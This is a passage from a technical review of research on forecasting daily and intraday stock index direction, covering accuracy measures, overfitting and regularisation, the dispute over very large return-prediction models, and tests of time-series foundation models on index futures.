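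The best prediction is still always "up", so the edge is zero. To detect the benefit of knowing the volatility, researchers need a measure that scores the probability itself. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of a rise and the outcome, counted as 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall, so lower is better. Suppose half of all days have a volatility of 0.5% and the other half 2%. Stating the average probability of 52.0% every day gives a Brier score of 0.24960, and stating the correct probability for each kind of day lowers it to 0.24946. An improvement this small would be very hard to detect at a daily horizon.

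Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006), in *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*, tested the idea on the stock markets of several developed countries. They also allowed for changes in the skew and tail thickness of returns, and reported "some success" on the Brier score and similar measures.

A direction model can use this relationship without producing a separate volatility forecast. He, Lv and Zhou (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing with Probability Forecasts*, apply the same formula to the chance that a stock beats a benchmark. They point out that we can observe whether the stock beat the benchmark, but not the ratio of its expected return to its volatility. A model trained on such outcomes learns about both parts of the ratio. The same applies to a network trained on whether an index rose or fell, so volatility inputs can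 improve its probabilities even if they don't help it predict the average return.

Brou and Luger drop Zhang's assumption that the sign and size of a return are independent, and let the probability of a rise depend on the size of the move in the same month. They first model the size, then the sign for each possible size, and combine the two into an expected return. In their artificial example, one variable determines the sign of the return and another determines its size, so the two together can predict the return perfectly. The best linear regression on the same variables still leaves 59.5% of the squared error.

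Their monthly US data contain a milder version of this. The short-term interest rate has a correlation of −0.143 with the sign of the next month's return, but only −0.097 with the return itself. Some credit-market variables correlate more strongly with the size of the return. The method forecasts monthly returns better than linear regression, though copula-based models, which link sign and size differently, perform about as well. These results use economic data and monthly returns, so they are weak evidence of how much the method would help with daily prices.

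### When returns are not normal

Daily returns have fat tails, with more very large and very small moves than a normal distribution of the same standard deviation. A weak signal affects the market's direction mostly on days with small moves, when a slight shift can turn a fall into a rise. If the signal is the same size every day, fat tails therefore raise the accuracy for a given IC.

Pfeffer and colleagues treat a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom as typical of daily share returns. With noise from that distribution, an IC of 0.05 gives an accuracy of about 52.0%, compared with 51.6% under the normal assumption. A given accuracy therefore implies a smaller IC and a smaller R² than it would with normal noise, which is consistent with Zhang's lower estimates of κ for actual indexes.

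Their Bitcoin results are consistent with this. For 16 of the 18 models, accuracy was higher than the arcsine formula predicts from the measured correlation. One model had a correlation of 0.046, for which the formula predicts 51.5% accuracy, but it was right 53.1% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the 18 models share two test periods and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

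Changing volatility is one source of fat tails. If the signal stays the same size as volatility changes, it is larger relative to the noise on calm days, and accuracy is higher than the formula gives. If the signal and the forecasts grow in proportion to volatility, the formula still holds. Accuracy can be lower than the formula gives if a model's IC comes mostly from a few very large moves. For example, a model that predicted a few crashes and guessed on every other day could have a respectable IC and an accuracy close to 50%.

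The share of up days also increases when volatility varies from day to day, even if its overall level stays the same. Suppose the average return is always 0.04%, and volatility is 0.6% on four days out of five and 1.9% on the fifth. The overall standard deviation is still about 1%, but the index rises on 52.3% of days, compared with 51.6% when volatility is constant.

Skew can have a larger effect. Stock index returns tend to have negative skew, meaning that the largest falls are bigger than the largest rises. For the average to stay the same, ordinary days have to be slightly better, so there are more up days. With an average return of 0.04% and a standard deviation of 1%, a skewness of −0.3 adds about two percentage points to the share of up days, bringing it to roughly 53.6%. That is close to the S&P 500's actual 53.7%, although fat tails and changing volatility also contribute. The always-up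 rule gets these two points without any forecasting, so negative skew makes the rule harder for a model to beat. Positive skew has the opposite effect, so an asset with occasional very large gains can fall on most days even though its average return is positive.

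## Why a network learns little from a few thousand noisy days

Even when past prices contain a weak signal, a model has to estimate it from a limited history. Thirty years of daily prices cover only about 7,500 trading days, and each day's return is almost entirely noise. A model fitted to these days learns some of the signal and some of the noise, and the noise it learns makes its forecasts worse on new days.

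For a linear regression, the damage is easy to calculate. Measure returns in units of their standard deviation, and rescale the P inputs so that each has a standard deviation of 1 and none is correlated with another. After T days of training, the error in each estimated coefficient has a variance of about 1/T. On a new day, that error multiplies an input whose variance is 1, so it adds about 1/T to the variance of the forecast error. All P coefficients together add P/T, which gives

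R² on new days ≈ true R² − P/T.

The true R² is the signal's share of the variance, and a model with the right coefficients would reach it. The approximation holds when P is much smaller than T.

Suppose the true R² is 0.25%, equivalent to an IC of 0.05, and a regression with 20 parameters is fitted to 5,000 days of data, or about 20 years. Estimation error lowers the R² on new days by 20/5,000, or 0.4 percentage points, to −0.15%. The fitted model therefore does worse than forecasting the average return every day, even though the signal is real and the model has the right inputs. It would need 8,000 days, about 32 years, to match that forecast. With 5,000 days, an additional input improves the forecasts only if it explains more than 0.02% of the variance.

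The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of parameters, keeping the total signal the same. The accuracies come from the arcsine formula, so they assume normally distributed returns with a mean of zero.

| Parameters | Cost of estimation error | R² on new days | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.23% | 51.5% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 0.40% | −0.15% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 2.0% | −1.75% | 50.5% |
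| 250 | 5.0% | −4.75% | 50.3% |

With the right coefficients, accuracy would be 51.6%, so the 20-parameter model keeps more than half of the possible advantage over a coin toss. But when the market tends to rise, the model does worse than always predicting "up". If the chance of a rise is 53.7%, the model predicts a fall on about one day in eight, but the index rises on 51.7% of those days. This makes the model about 0.4 percentage points less accurate than always predicting "up".

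Even a small neural network has thousands of parameters. The approximation doesn't apply to it directly, because training methods usually limit how freely these parameters can fit the data. The strength of those limits largely determines whether the network's forecasts are better than a constant forecast.

### Why forecasts collapse to a constant

The 20-parameter model would do better if its forecasts were closer to the average return. Only 38% of their variance comes from the signal (0.25/0.65), and the rest comes from estimation error. Multiplying each forecast's distance from the average return by 0.38 raises the R² from −0.15% to about 0.10%. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, the adjusted forecasts have a standard deviation of only 0.03%. If the market has a 53.7% chance of rising each day, the adjusted model predicts a fall about once in three years, so it barely differs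 from the always-up rule.

Wan and colleagues derive the general limit. When a forecast has the scale that minimises squared error,

(standard deviation of forecasts) / (standard deviation of returns) = |IC|.

Even the best possible model, if its true R² is 0.25%, should produce forecasts that vary only 5% as much as returns. A model that can't separate the signal from the noise should vary its forecasts even less, and the safest option is to predict the same value every day.

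In *The Limits of Complexity*, Kang (2026) trained an LSTM with about 15,000 parameters to predict next-day returns for 2,439 Korean stocks from 2020 to 2024. Its inputs were ten days of net purchases by foreign, institutional and individual investors. The network's forecasts were all the same, with a standard deviation of zero, and its attention mechanism weighted all ten days equally.

The LSTM's hit rate was 47.5%, which Kang describes as worse than random guessing. But a constant forecast amounts to always predicting the same direction, so its hit rate doesn't measure skill. Kang also reports a correlation of −0.066 between these forecasts and returns. A constant can't correlate with returns, so either the forecasts varied slightly or the two results came from different runs.

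The study had 2.79 million observations, but they covered only about 1,230 trading days. Shares tend to move together on the same day, so thousands of stocks provide far less independent information than they would if they moved independently. Including more stocks also doesn't add to the number of days available for learning to predict an index's direction.

Collapse doesn't prove that the inputs contain no signal. In Kang's study, a linear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.121 with returns after Kang divided each investor group's purchases by the company's market value. Since both the inputs and the model changed, the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference. Planting an artificial signal of known strength in the data tests more directly what a network can learn.

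Wan and colleagues instead varied what the models had to predict. They used foundation models, including TimesFM and Chronos, to forecast hourly returns for 1,000 US stocks, and the forecasts were nearly flat. When they used the same method to forecast trading volume for those stocks, the flatness largely disappeared. Volume is much easier to predict, which suggests that the return forecasts were flat because the signal in returns is weak, not because the models were faulty. They also compared the size of forecasts with predictability in 97 configurations of a public forecasting benchmark, all of which were more predictable than the stock returns.

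Collapse affects both TimesFM, which trains on squared error, and Chronos, which trains by predicting probabilities for the fixed levels to which it rounds each value. Wan and colleagues' definition of collapse also includes failing to rank the stocks correctly against each other. None of the training objectives they surveyed scores forecasts for all the stocks together. When they trained directly on the correlation across stocks, the ranking improved, but the forecasts could become more than 20 times as variable as the returns. A combined objective nearly tripled the correlation and kept the forecasts at a reasonable scale. Better ranking helps investors who choose between stocks, but not someone who predicts a single index.

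### How regularisation decides the result

Regularisation restricts how closely a model can fit its training data. In ridge regression, the model minimises

(average squared error) + z × (sum of squared coefficients),

where z is a penalty that the researcher chooses. A larger z makes all the coefficients smaller. Neural networks use related methods, such as penalties on large weights and early stopping, which ends training when the validation error stops falling.

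The number of parameters is a poor guide to the complexity of a regularised model. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, use the effective degrees of freedom instead:

1 + Σ dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + z).

Each dⱼ² is the variance of the training inputs in one of their independent directions, and the extra 1 is for the average return. With no penalty, each direction counts as a full parameter. As the penalty z grows, each term approaches zero and the model's forecasts approach the average return. A model with 1,000 inputs and a very large penalty has about one effective parameter, while an unpenalised model with 15 inputs has 16.

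In the 20-parameter example, the best penalty is the loss from estimation error divided by the signal, 0.4%/0.25% = 1.6. Ridge regression then multiplies every coefficient by 1/(1 + 1.6), or 0.38, the factor that gave the best R² above. The effective number of parameters falls from 21 to about 9. Halving the signal would double the best penalty. With no signal, the best penalty would be infinite, which Guo and colleagues also prove for models with very many inputs.

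Lasso, another common method, penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. It works well when a few inputs have large effects. But if the 20 inputs contribute equally to the signal, each true coefficient is 0.011, while the typical error in estimating it from 5,000 days is 0.014. An input that matters often gets a smaller estimated coefficient than one that doesn't, so lasso discards much of the signal and keeps some of the noise. Ridge regression keeps all the inputs, so some of their errors cancel.

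According to Laguerre, Shen and Xiu reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They showed that when the signal is weak and there are many inputs, ridge regression beats a constant forecast of zero only if the penalty stays substantial, and that lasso is unsuitable for extracting such a signal.

*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) reports a partial exception in models that use company characteristics to explain returns across many stocks. A method that keeps relatively few inputs achieved a higher Sharpe ratio than one that spreads weight over all of them, but only when there were extremely many candidate inputs. The second method had no ridge penalty, so the result doesn't show that selecting inputs works better than a well-chosen penalty.

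Laguerre calculates when a ridge model should beat a forecast of zero. The model is a simplified neural network that first passes its inputs through many random nonlinear functions. Below a minimum ridge penalty, forecasting zero has the smaller expected error at every signal strength. For each penalty above that minimum, forecasting zero has the smaller expected error when the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, is below a certain threshold. The model needs a larger penalty to beat zero when the signal is weaker.

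A researcher usually chooses the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model with several penalties and keeping the one with the smallest error on data held back from training. Guo and colleagues prove that with enough data this works as well as knowing the best penalty in advance. But the held-back data are as noisy as the training data. When the true R² is 0.25%, the errors from reasonable penalties differ by a small fraction of a percent of the variance, and a few unusual days can determine which penalty is chosen.

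### Drift

These calculations assume that the relation between inputs and returns stays the same. If it weakens after training, even a perfect estimate of the old relation can be useless for forecasting returns. For example, if each true coefficient halves, forecasts based on the old coefficients are twice as large as they should be, and their R² is exactly zero. They still predict direction better than a coin toss, though less well than before.

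If the relation reverses, the predicted direction is wrong more often than right. In the stock indexes that Baltussen and colleagues studied, the correlation between successive daily returns was about 0.05 for decades and later turned negative. If it went from 0.05 to −0.05, a model that had learned the old value exactly would have an R² of −0.75% and an accuracy of 48.4% in the later period. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both periods would estimate a correlation of about zero.

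This makes it hard to choose how much history to use. With 20 parameters and a true R² of 0.25%, the estimation error from five years of data (about 1,250 days) would be 1.6%, more than six times the signal. Thirty years would reduce the error to 0.27%, still slightly more than the signal, but many of those days might come from a market that worked differently.

Laguerre finds that drift always raises the signal-to-noise ratio that a model needs to beat a zero forecast. If the signal weakens during the test period, the model does worse than it would in a stable market, and the gap grows with the number of random features. Laguerre therefore recommends a penalty large enough to allow for a weaker signal in the future. This larger penalty flattens the forecast, which makes it somewhat less accurate if the old relation continues.

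### The dispute over very large models

The approximation at the start of this section suggests that adding parameters only makes predictions worse. But in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) claim to prove that simple models "severely understate return predictability" compared with models that have more parameters than observations.

In the main test in *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025), models forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 1926 to 2020, using 14 economic and financial variables and the previous month's return. Each model turned these 15 numbers into as many as 12,000 random features, by taking sines of random weighted sums, and fitted a coefficient to each feature using only the latest 12 months of data. The largest model therefore had 1,000 parameters for every observation. The trading strategy based on it had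 an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Kelly advises forecasters to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of parameters.

Very large models can avoid extreme errors because the usual fitting method favors small coefficients. When the number of parameters P equals the number of observations T, generally only one set of coefficients fits the training data exactly, and it is often very unstable. When P is larger, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Adding more features allows an exact fit with even smaller coefficients, which makes the forecasts less variable. The error on new data therefore rises to a peak at P = T and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

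For uncorrelated features and P greater than T, Guo and colleagues give the cost of estimation error, as a share of the noise variance, as

1 / (P/T − 1).

At 1,000 parameters per observation, this is only 0.1%, but it is small because the forecasts hardly vary. The improvement can come entirely from the forecasts moving towards a constant, even if the model has learned no signal.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows what the 12,000-feature model does with its 12 months of data. Whenever there are more features than observations, the forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training data. The weights depend on how closely today's inputs resemble the inputs from each past month. With thousands of random features, the similarity between today's inputs x and those from k months ago is approximately

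exp(−2 × squared distance between x today and x k months ago).

Economic variables such as the ratio of dividends to share prices change slowly, so the most recent months nearly always resemble the present most. The model therefore gives recent returns the most weight and trades as if they will continue, which is a momentum strategy. When the variables become more volatile, past months resemble the present less, so the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions.

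Nagel built a simple strategy with these two properties. It gives steadily declining weights to the past 12 monthly returns and divides the result by the recent variance of the economic variables. It performed about as well as the 12,000-feature model and accounted for most of that model's abnormal return.

This alone wouldn't show that the large model had failed to learn, since it might have learned from the data that momentum was profitable. Nagel therefore altered the return data so that rises tended to be followed by falls, and falls by rises. A model that learned from its training data should have switched to trading on reversals, but the 12,000-feature model kept trading on momentum and lost money. In a second test, Nagel replaced the economic variables with artificial ones that kept their persistence and changing volatility but lost most of their predictive content. The model earned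 nearly the same abnormal returns as it had with the real variables.

Guo and colleagues added an intercept (a constant term with no penalty) to the model and subtracted each feature's average. The unpenalised version then had an R² of about −1% relative to the average of the previous 12 months. When they chose the penalty each month by cross-validation, it reached the maximum allowed in 48% of months. The typical model had 12,000 features but only about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom.

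The strategy's returns depended heavily on the period. From 1931 to 1974, the unpenalised model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.56, compared with 0.46 for the market. From 1975 to 2020, the model's ratio fell to 0.34 while the market's rose to 0.56, and no version of the model showed significant skill at timing the market. A strategy based only on the 12-month average showed the same pattern. Guo and colleagues also gave the model economic data from randomly chosen other periods, which should have made forecasting impossible. The model's Sharpe ratio with the correct data was higher than only a third of its ratios with mismatched data.

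*Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) mentions at least six papers that challenged the findings, several of which Nagel summarises. Berk argued that nobody could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because they were averages over 1,000 versions of the model with different random features. Buncic found that the advantage of larger models disappeared when the versions' forecasts were averaged before the strategy was evaluated. Fallahgoul calculated that samples this small contain too little information for a model to learn a complex relation.

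Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that these challenges have little bearing on the original theory or results. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from its effective complexity after regularisation. Against Buncic, they argue that an average of many simple models is in effect a complex model. *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of seminar slides, summarises their reason for leaving out the intercept, which was to prevent the model from learning the familiar momentum effect. Kelly and Malamud agree that versions with an intercept behave much like a momentum strategy.

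The reply to Buncic is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model's positions still followed momentum in Nagel's altered data. Guo and colleagues also attribute the original model's success without an intercept to its correlation with the 12-month average. So there is only weak evidence that the 12,000-feature model learned a complex relation from 12 months of data.

These criticisms don't refute the theory of double descent, and Guo and colleagues reproduce the pattern in their data. A very large model need not do worse than a small one if regularisation, or the preference for small coefficients, keeps its forecasts stable. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) finds that further gains from size vanish at about 10 features per observation in theory and 50 in the data.

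A model of daily returns can train on thousands of observations instead of 12, so it doesn't have to rely only on the latest few. Nagel notes that with a long history, the same method would find past periods that resembled the present and average the returns that followed. But he warns that even several decades may be too little data when the inputs can combine in many ways, because most combinations will have occurred rarely or never.

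### Signal that exists but cannot be learned

A model might have a low R² on new data even when there is signal, because the signal is hard to learn. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) try to measure how much signal a model could be missing. They begin with models whose forecasts are weighted sums of the training returns. These include ridge regression and, approximately, very wide neural networks.

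The noise in those past returns enters the forecast along with the signal. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent from one period to the next, it adds σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the forecast's error. Let L be the average of this sum over the test period. A researcher can calculate L from the inputs without knowing the returns. For an ordinary regression with few inputs, L is about P/T.

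The average squared error on new data must then be at least σ²(1 + L), because even a perfect model would have an error of σ². Dividing by the variance of returns and rearranging gives a lower bound on the true R²:

true R² ≥ (R² on new data + L) / (1 + L).

In the 20-parameter example, L is 0.4% and the R² on new days is −0.15%, so the bound is 0.25%, which is the true R². A later presentation with the same title (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2026) gives an example with a larger gap. If L is 25% and a model has an R² of −5%, the true R² is at least 16%. Overfitting to pure noise should have produced an R² of about −25%, so the model must have fitted some real pattern.

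They applied the bound to monthly US market returns, training models with up to 20,000 random features on data from 1933 to 1989 and testing them on 1990 to 2024. With one type of feature, the inferred true R² was at least about 20%. Their best model achieved an R² of 2%, or 3% in the 2026 update. On this reading, a complex relation makes returns highly predictable, but nobody has enough data to learn it.

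Some of their other results support the method. In simulations with a known signal, the bound, adjusted for sampling error, stayed below the true R². They also calculated the bound for 14 financial variables and compared it with the best R² their models achieved for each. With one type of feature, the two had a correlation of 0.80, so the bound gave some indication of which variables a better model could predict. For market returns, however, the models' R² was far below the bound.

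The result assumes that every month's noise comes from the same distribution and is independent of the predictors. But in real markets, volatile months cluster together, and one of the predictors is the stock market's recent variance. A model may therefore match calm test months with calm training months, whose returns contain less noise than average. Overfitting then harms its forecasts less than L implies, and the difference appears as signal in the bound.

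The error could be large. Suppose there is no signal and L is 1, so the expected R² on new data is −100%. If 40% less noise enters the forecasts than the assumption implies, the R² will be −60%, and the formula will give a true R² of at least 20%.

Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by dividing each variable by its recent standard deviation and limiting extreme values. They also report that the bound still works in simulations with clustered volatility. But the noise in the no-signal simulation they describe comes from a separate random process, so its volatility is unrelated to the predictors. They therefore leave untested the more troublesome case, in which volatility is related to the predictors.

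The result also depends on the type of random feature used. With a different type, the lower bound for market returns falls to 9%, or 6% in the 2026 update. This doesn't contradict the higher bound, but it makes the finding weaker. The published figures are also the highest bounds across many model sizes. Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, but the highest of many is more likely to be too high than a single bound would be.

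A true R² of 20% would also imply remarkable profits. Chen and colleagues show that for an investor who knew the signal,

average squared Sharpe ratio = R² / (1 − R²).

An R² of 20% corresponds to a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, or about 1.7 a year. The US market's Sharpe ratio from 1931 to 2020 was 0.51, according to Guo and colleagues. Competition should have removed most of a signal with a Sharpe ratio more than three times the market's.

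An inflated bound is a simpler explanation than a large signal that everyone has missed. Chen and colleagues can answer that investors face the same limits as researchers, and that competition can't remove a signal nobody has learned. That argument is consistent, but investors have had far more than 14 monthly series, and finding even a small part of such a signal would have been very profitable.

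Chen and colleagues present the bound mainly as a guide to research, for example when a firm is deciding whether to buy a dataset or keep looking for a better model. It could be useful for that if its assumptions hold. But even a correct bound doesn't improve anyone's forecasts, because a trader's accuracy depends on the relation the model has learned, and the bound doesn't describe the part it has missed.

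Even with a monthly R² of 20%, the next day would be hard to predict. If the signal were spread evenly over a month's 21 trading days, the daily R² would be about 1.2%. A trader who knew the signal perfectly would be right about the market's direction on about 53.5% of days, before allowing for its tendency to rise. More years of data would bring a fitted model's accuracy closer to 53.5% if the relation it learns stayed the same over those years.

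## What tests of deep learning on market prices have found

The best-known early test of deep learning on share prices found an edge that later faded. Fischer and Krauss (2018), in *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions*, gave an LSTM each S&P 500 stock's last 240 daily returns. The network estimated the chance that the stock would beat the median stock the next day. In a simulation from 1992 to 2015, they bought the ten stocks with the highest estimates each day and sold short the ten with the lowest. The predictions for these 20 stocks were right 54.3% of the time. Half of all stocks beat the median by definition, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, even in a rising market.

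The portfolio earned an average of 0.46% a day before trading costs and 0.26% after them, which is a very large return. But from about 2010, its returns after costs fluctuated around zero, and Fischer and Krauss suggest that other traders had eliminated the pattern by exploiting it. Their task was also easier than predicting an index, because the model could choose the 20 stocks with the most extreme estimates out of about 500, while an index model has to predict the same index every day.

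Some early studies of the index itself reported higher accuracy, using much less data. Zhong and Enke (2019), in *Predicting the daily return direction of the stock market*, predicted the next-day direction of SPY from 60 daily inputs, including recent returns, trading volume, interest rates and exchange rates. They tested 51 deep networks on 377 days ending in May 2013. The deep networks were right on 57.0% to 59.9% of those days, compared with 57.3% to 58.9% for three smaller networks.

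These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the share of up days in the test period. Of the 51 deep networks, 35 were more accurate on the test days than on their training days. Models normally do worse on new data, so the test period was probably easier to predict, as it would be if the market rose unusually often. Each score covers 377 days and has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, and the 59.9% score is the best of 51 on those same days.

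Recent tests on index prices have mostly been less favourable. For example, Sitaula and Opitz found that none of their model families had a lower average error than a forecast of no change, which was off by an average of 53.16 index points. They suggest that prices within the day might be easier to predict, because traders may have removed most short-term patterns by the close. Two large studies from 2026 tested deep networks on prices within the day.

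### Nine networks on hourly prices

Saidd compared nine kinds of network on twelve assets: four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four stock indices (the Dow Jones, S&P 500, Nasdaq 100 and DAX). For each asset, Saidd split 30,000 overlapping windows of hourly prices by date into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The networks forecast the next 4 hours of prices from the previous 24 hours, or the next 24 hours from the previous 96.

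Saidd ran 918 experiments. Of these, 270 were trials to choose settings, split equally among the kinds of network. The other 648 were final training runs, three for each combination of network, asset and horizon, each from a different random starting point.

The average accuracy was 50.08% across all combinations of network, asset class and horizon. The results for the stock indices were similar. The table also shows each network's typical price error, averaged over the four indices and both horizons.

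| Network | Price error (index points) | Accuracy, 4-hour forecasts | Accuracy, 24-hour forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 111 | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| PatchTST | 112 | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| iTransformer | 114 | 49.9% | 50.2% |
| TimeXer | 114 | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| DLinear | 124 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| N-HiTS | 135 | 50.8% | 49.9% |
| TimesNet | 173 | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Autoformer | 180 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
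| LSTM | 1,549 | 49.9% | 50.0% |

Saidd found statistically significant differences in price error between most pairs of networks across all the assets. On the indices, the LSTM's error was 14 times ModernTCN's, but their directional accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other. A network can therefore be much better than its rivals at forecasting the price level without being useful for predicting direction. Saidd's ranking doesn't include a no-change forecast, so it doesn't show whether even the best network beat that baseline.

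TimeXer's 50.9% is the highest of the 18 index scores. The test covers roughly 4,500 hours for each index, which gives a standard error between 0.4 and 0.75 percentage points, depending on how closely the four indices move together. The best of 18 scores could easily be this high by chance.

A baseline of 50% is reasonable for hourly data because prices drift upward very little in an hour. The S&P 500's average hourly return in the sample was about 0.002%, with a standard deviation of 0.235%. If returns were normal, always predicting a rise would be right 50.3% of the time. Past returns also offered little for a network to find. The correlation between successive hourly returns was −0.026, so by the arcsine formula, a rule that always predicts a reversal would be right 50.8% of the time.

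The study differs from next-day classification in two ways. Its accuracy measure compares each hourly step of the forecast with the actual hourly move, so even the 24-hour score isn't the share of days it got the overall direction right. The networks also learned to minimise squared price error, not to predict the sign. Saidd points out that this kind of training can flatten forecasts and push accuracy towards 50% even if the direction is partly predictable. The results are good evidence that this common way of training networks doesn't yield an hourly edge, but Saidd cautions that they may not carry over to daily data.

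### A test of foundation models with the analysis fixed in advance

Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested whether time-series foundation models could predict Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures without further training, at horizons of 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The main test used five models: Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex. Upadhyay separately tested a sixth, Kronos-small. Kronos is a finance model trained on more than 12 billion records of market prices and volumes.

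Each model received the last 400 one-minute records. Upadhyay tested the five main models on four versions of the input: prices, returns, returns divided by recent volatility, and returns measured each time a fixed number of contracts had traded. With four horizons and two markets, this made 160 combinations.

With this many combinations, a researcher could easily find one that looked good by chance or adjust the rules until one did. Upadhyay therefore wrote down the models, measures and pass rules on 2 November 2026 and developed the tests on data from 2023 and 2024. On 4 November, he locked the main tests, then opened the "blind" data. These data began in January 2025 and ended in May 2026 for the Nasdaq and April 2026 for the S&P 500. Later that day, he opened another 39 days of data from September and October 2026.

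The plan was less secure than one registered with an outside body, because Upadhyay recorded it in local logs and didn't keep the earlier versions. Before he finalized the plan, his software had also printed the average and standard deviation of the blind returns, but no individual returns or forecasts. A separate AI agent later recalculated the main results from the saved forecasts and found no critical errors.

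To pass, a combination needed an average absolute error at least 0.5% below that of the no-change forecast, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below the no-change error. None of the 160 passed, and all had larger errors than the no-change forecast, by 0.7% to more than a hundredfold. The largest errors came from the input based on contracts traded, which required some models to forecast hundreds of steps ahead, far more than they were designed for. In the later sample, Upadhyay tested 120 combinations without that input, and none beat the no-change forecast either.

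Training on Nasdaq futures didn't make Kronos-small more accurate than a forecast of no change. On the development data, the original model's average error for the Nasdaq was 72% above the no-change forecast's. A version trained from scratch on the futures reduced this to 10%, or 8% after tuning. Training the original model further on the same futures raised its error to 99% above the no-change forecast's.

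Upadhyay doesn't report hit rates. Bad scaling can hide some skill at predicting direction, so he rescaled the return-based forecasts by the factor that best fitted actual returns in the development data. The best rescaled forecasts had errors within about 0.4% of the no-change forecast's error, still short of the required improvement, and contained almost no information about direction.

Over the whole development period, the rank correlations between forecasts and returns were also weak, with none larger than 0.036 in either direction. If these were ordinary correlations, they would correspond to an accuracy of at most about 51.1%. Kronos-small scored much better on a different rank measure, calculated within each day, but a trivial rule also scores well on that measure when applied to random data.

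Upadhyay also tested forecasts of volatility, which is easier to predict than market direction. Over five minutes, Moirai beat a standard regression on past volatility in both markets. But Moirai's input already included a running average of recent squared returns, and that average alone was a more accurate forecast than Moirai's.

### A daily signal that was hard to confirm

The study's daily test is the closest to next-day index prediction. In the development data, Upadhyay had noticed that Kronos-small's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.133 with the next session's Nasdaq returns. Before opening the blind data, he set two conditions for confirming the signal. The correlation had to be positive and statistically significant, and trading in the predicted direction had to earn more than trading in random directions did in 95% of simulations. He first subtracted the forecast's average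 error over the previous 60 sessions, to remove any lasting bias towards rises or falls.

The table gives the results for both markets, with profits in dollars after costs for one small futures contract.

| Futures | Period | Sessions | Rank correlation | Profit from model's directions | Profit from always holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | Blind | 349 | 0.116 | $4,682 | $13,587 |
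| Nasdaq-100 | Later | 119 | −0.008 | $1,789 | −$2,499 |
| S&P 500 | Blind | 332 | 0.034 | $351 | $1,212 |
| S&P 500 | Later | 136 | 0.228 | $3,049 | $418 |

The Nasdaq correlation reappeared in the blind data, with a p-value of 0.015. But trading on it earned about a third as much as always holding the contract, and far less than the $16,219 needed to beat 95% of the random simulations, so the signal failed the trading condition. It then disappeared in the later Nasdaq data.

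But the trading condition was hard to meet. Judging by the random simulations, luck alone would typically change the profit by about $10,000 in either direction. If the arcsine formula's assumptions hold, a signal with a true correlation of 0.116 would earn about $17,000 on average over 349 sessions, only slightly more than the required amount. Such a signal would therefore have failed the condition nearly half the time.

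The later Nasdaq result is also inconclusive. With 119 sessions, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so −0.008 is compatible with a true value of either zero or 0.1. Weighting the two periods by their number of sessions gives an average correlation of about 0.08 for the Nasdaq and 0.09 for the S&P 500, each with a standard error of about 0.05. The two markets move together so closely that their results aren't independent confirmations.

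A true correlation of 0.09 would give about 53% accuracy, before allowing for the market's tendency to rise. The results are therefore consistent with either a small daily signal or none. Upadhyay is right not to claim the strong S&P 500 result, but that result is a reason to test the same model on new data.

A second daily hypothesis failed clearly. TiRex's Nasdaq forecasts had tended to be wrong in the development data, so Upadhyay planned to trade against them. This strategy lost $13,576 in the blind data.

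### Confident forecasts on random data

Upadhyay tested whether the models were responding to real patterns by giving them market data in which he had chosen the sign of each return at random. This preserved the sizes of the moves but destroyed any pattern in their direction. The models forecast moves of about the same size as on real data, with similar errors. A large predicted move from one of these models is therefore not evidence that it has found a pattern.

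Agreement between a model's own forecasts was no better as a guide. Kronos-small produces 20 possible price paths for each forecast, and on average about 18 of them pointed in the same direction. Yet the rank correlation between its forecasts and intraday returns was slightly negative in both markets. If such strong agreement were a reliable sign of accuracy, the model should have been right far more often than chance.

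Upadhyay found no sign that the models had memorised past prices. Their errors were nearly the same for years before and after their training data ended. Shifting Kronos's input dates by a year barely changed its forecasts.

### What the models missed and what the test could miss

A failure to find a signal means little if the test couldn't have detected one, so Upadhyay created artificial series with a known signal. He kept the sizes of real one-minute moves but made each move repeat the previous direction with a chosen probability. He counted a model as detecting the signal if it had a smaller average absolute error than the no-change forecast, a significantly smaller squared error, and a significant positive rank correlation.

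He compared the foundation models with a forecaster that was given the rule and with a ridge regression fitted to similar artificial data. The table gives the number of detections in 11 trials.

| Market and horizon | Chance that a move repeats | Forecaster that knew the rule | Ridge regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 70% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
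| S&P 500, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
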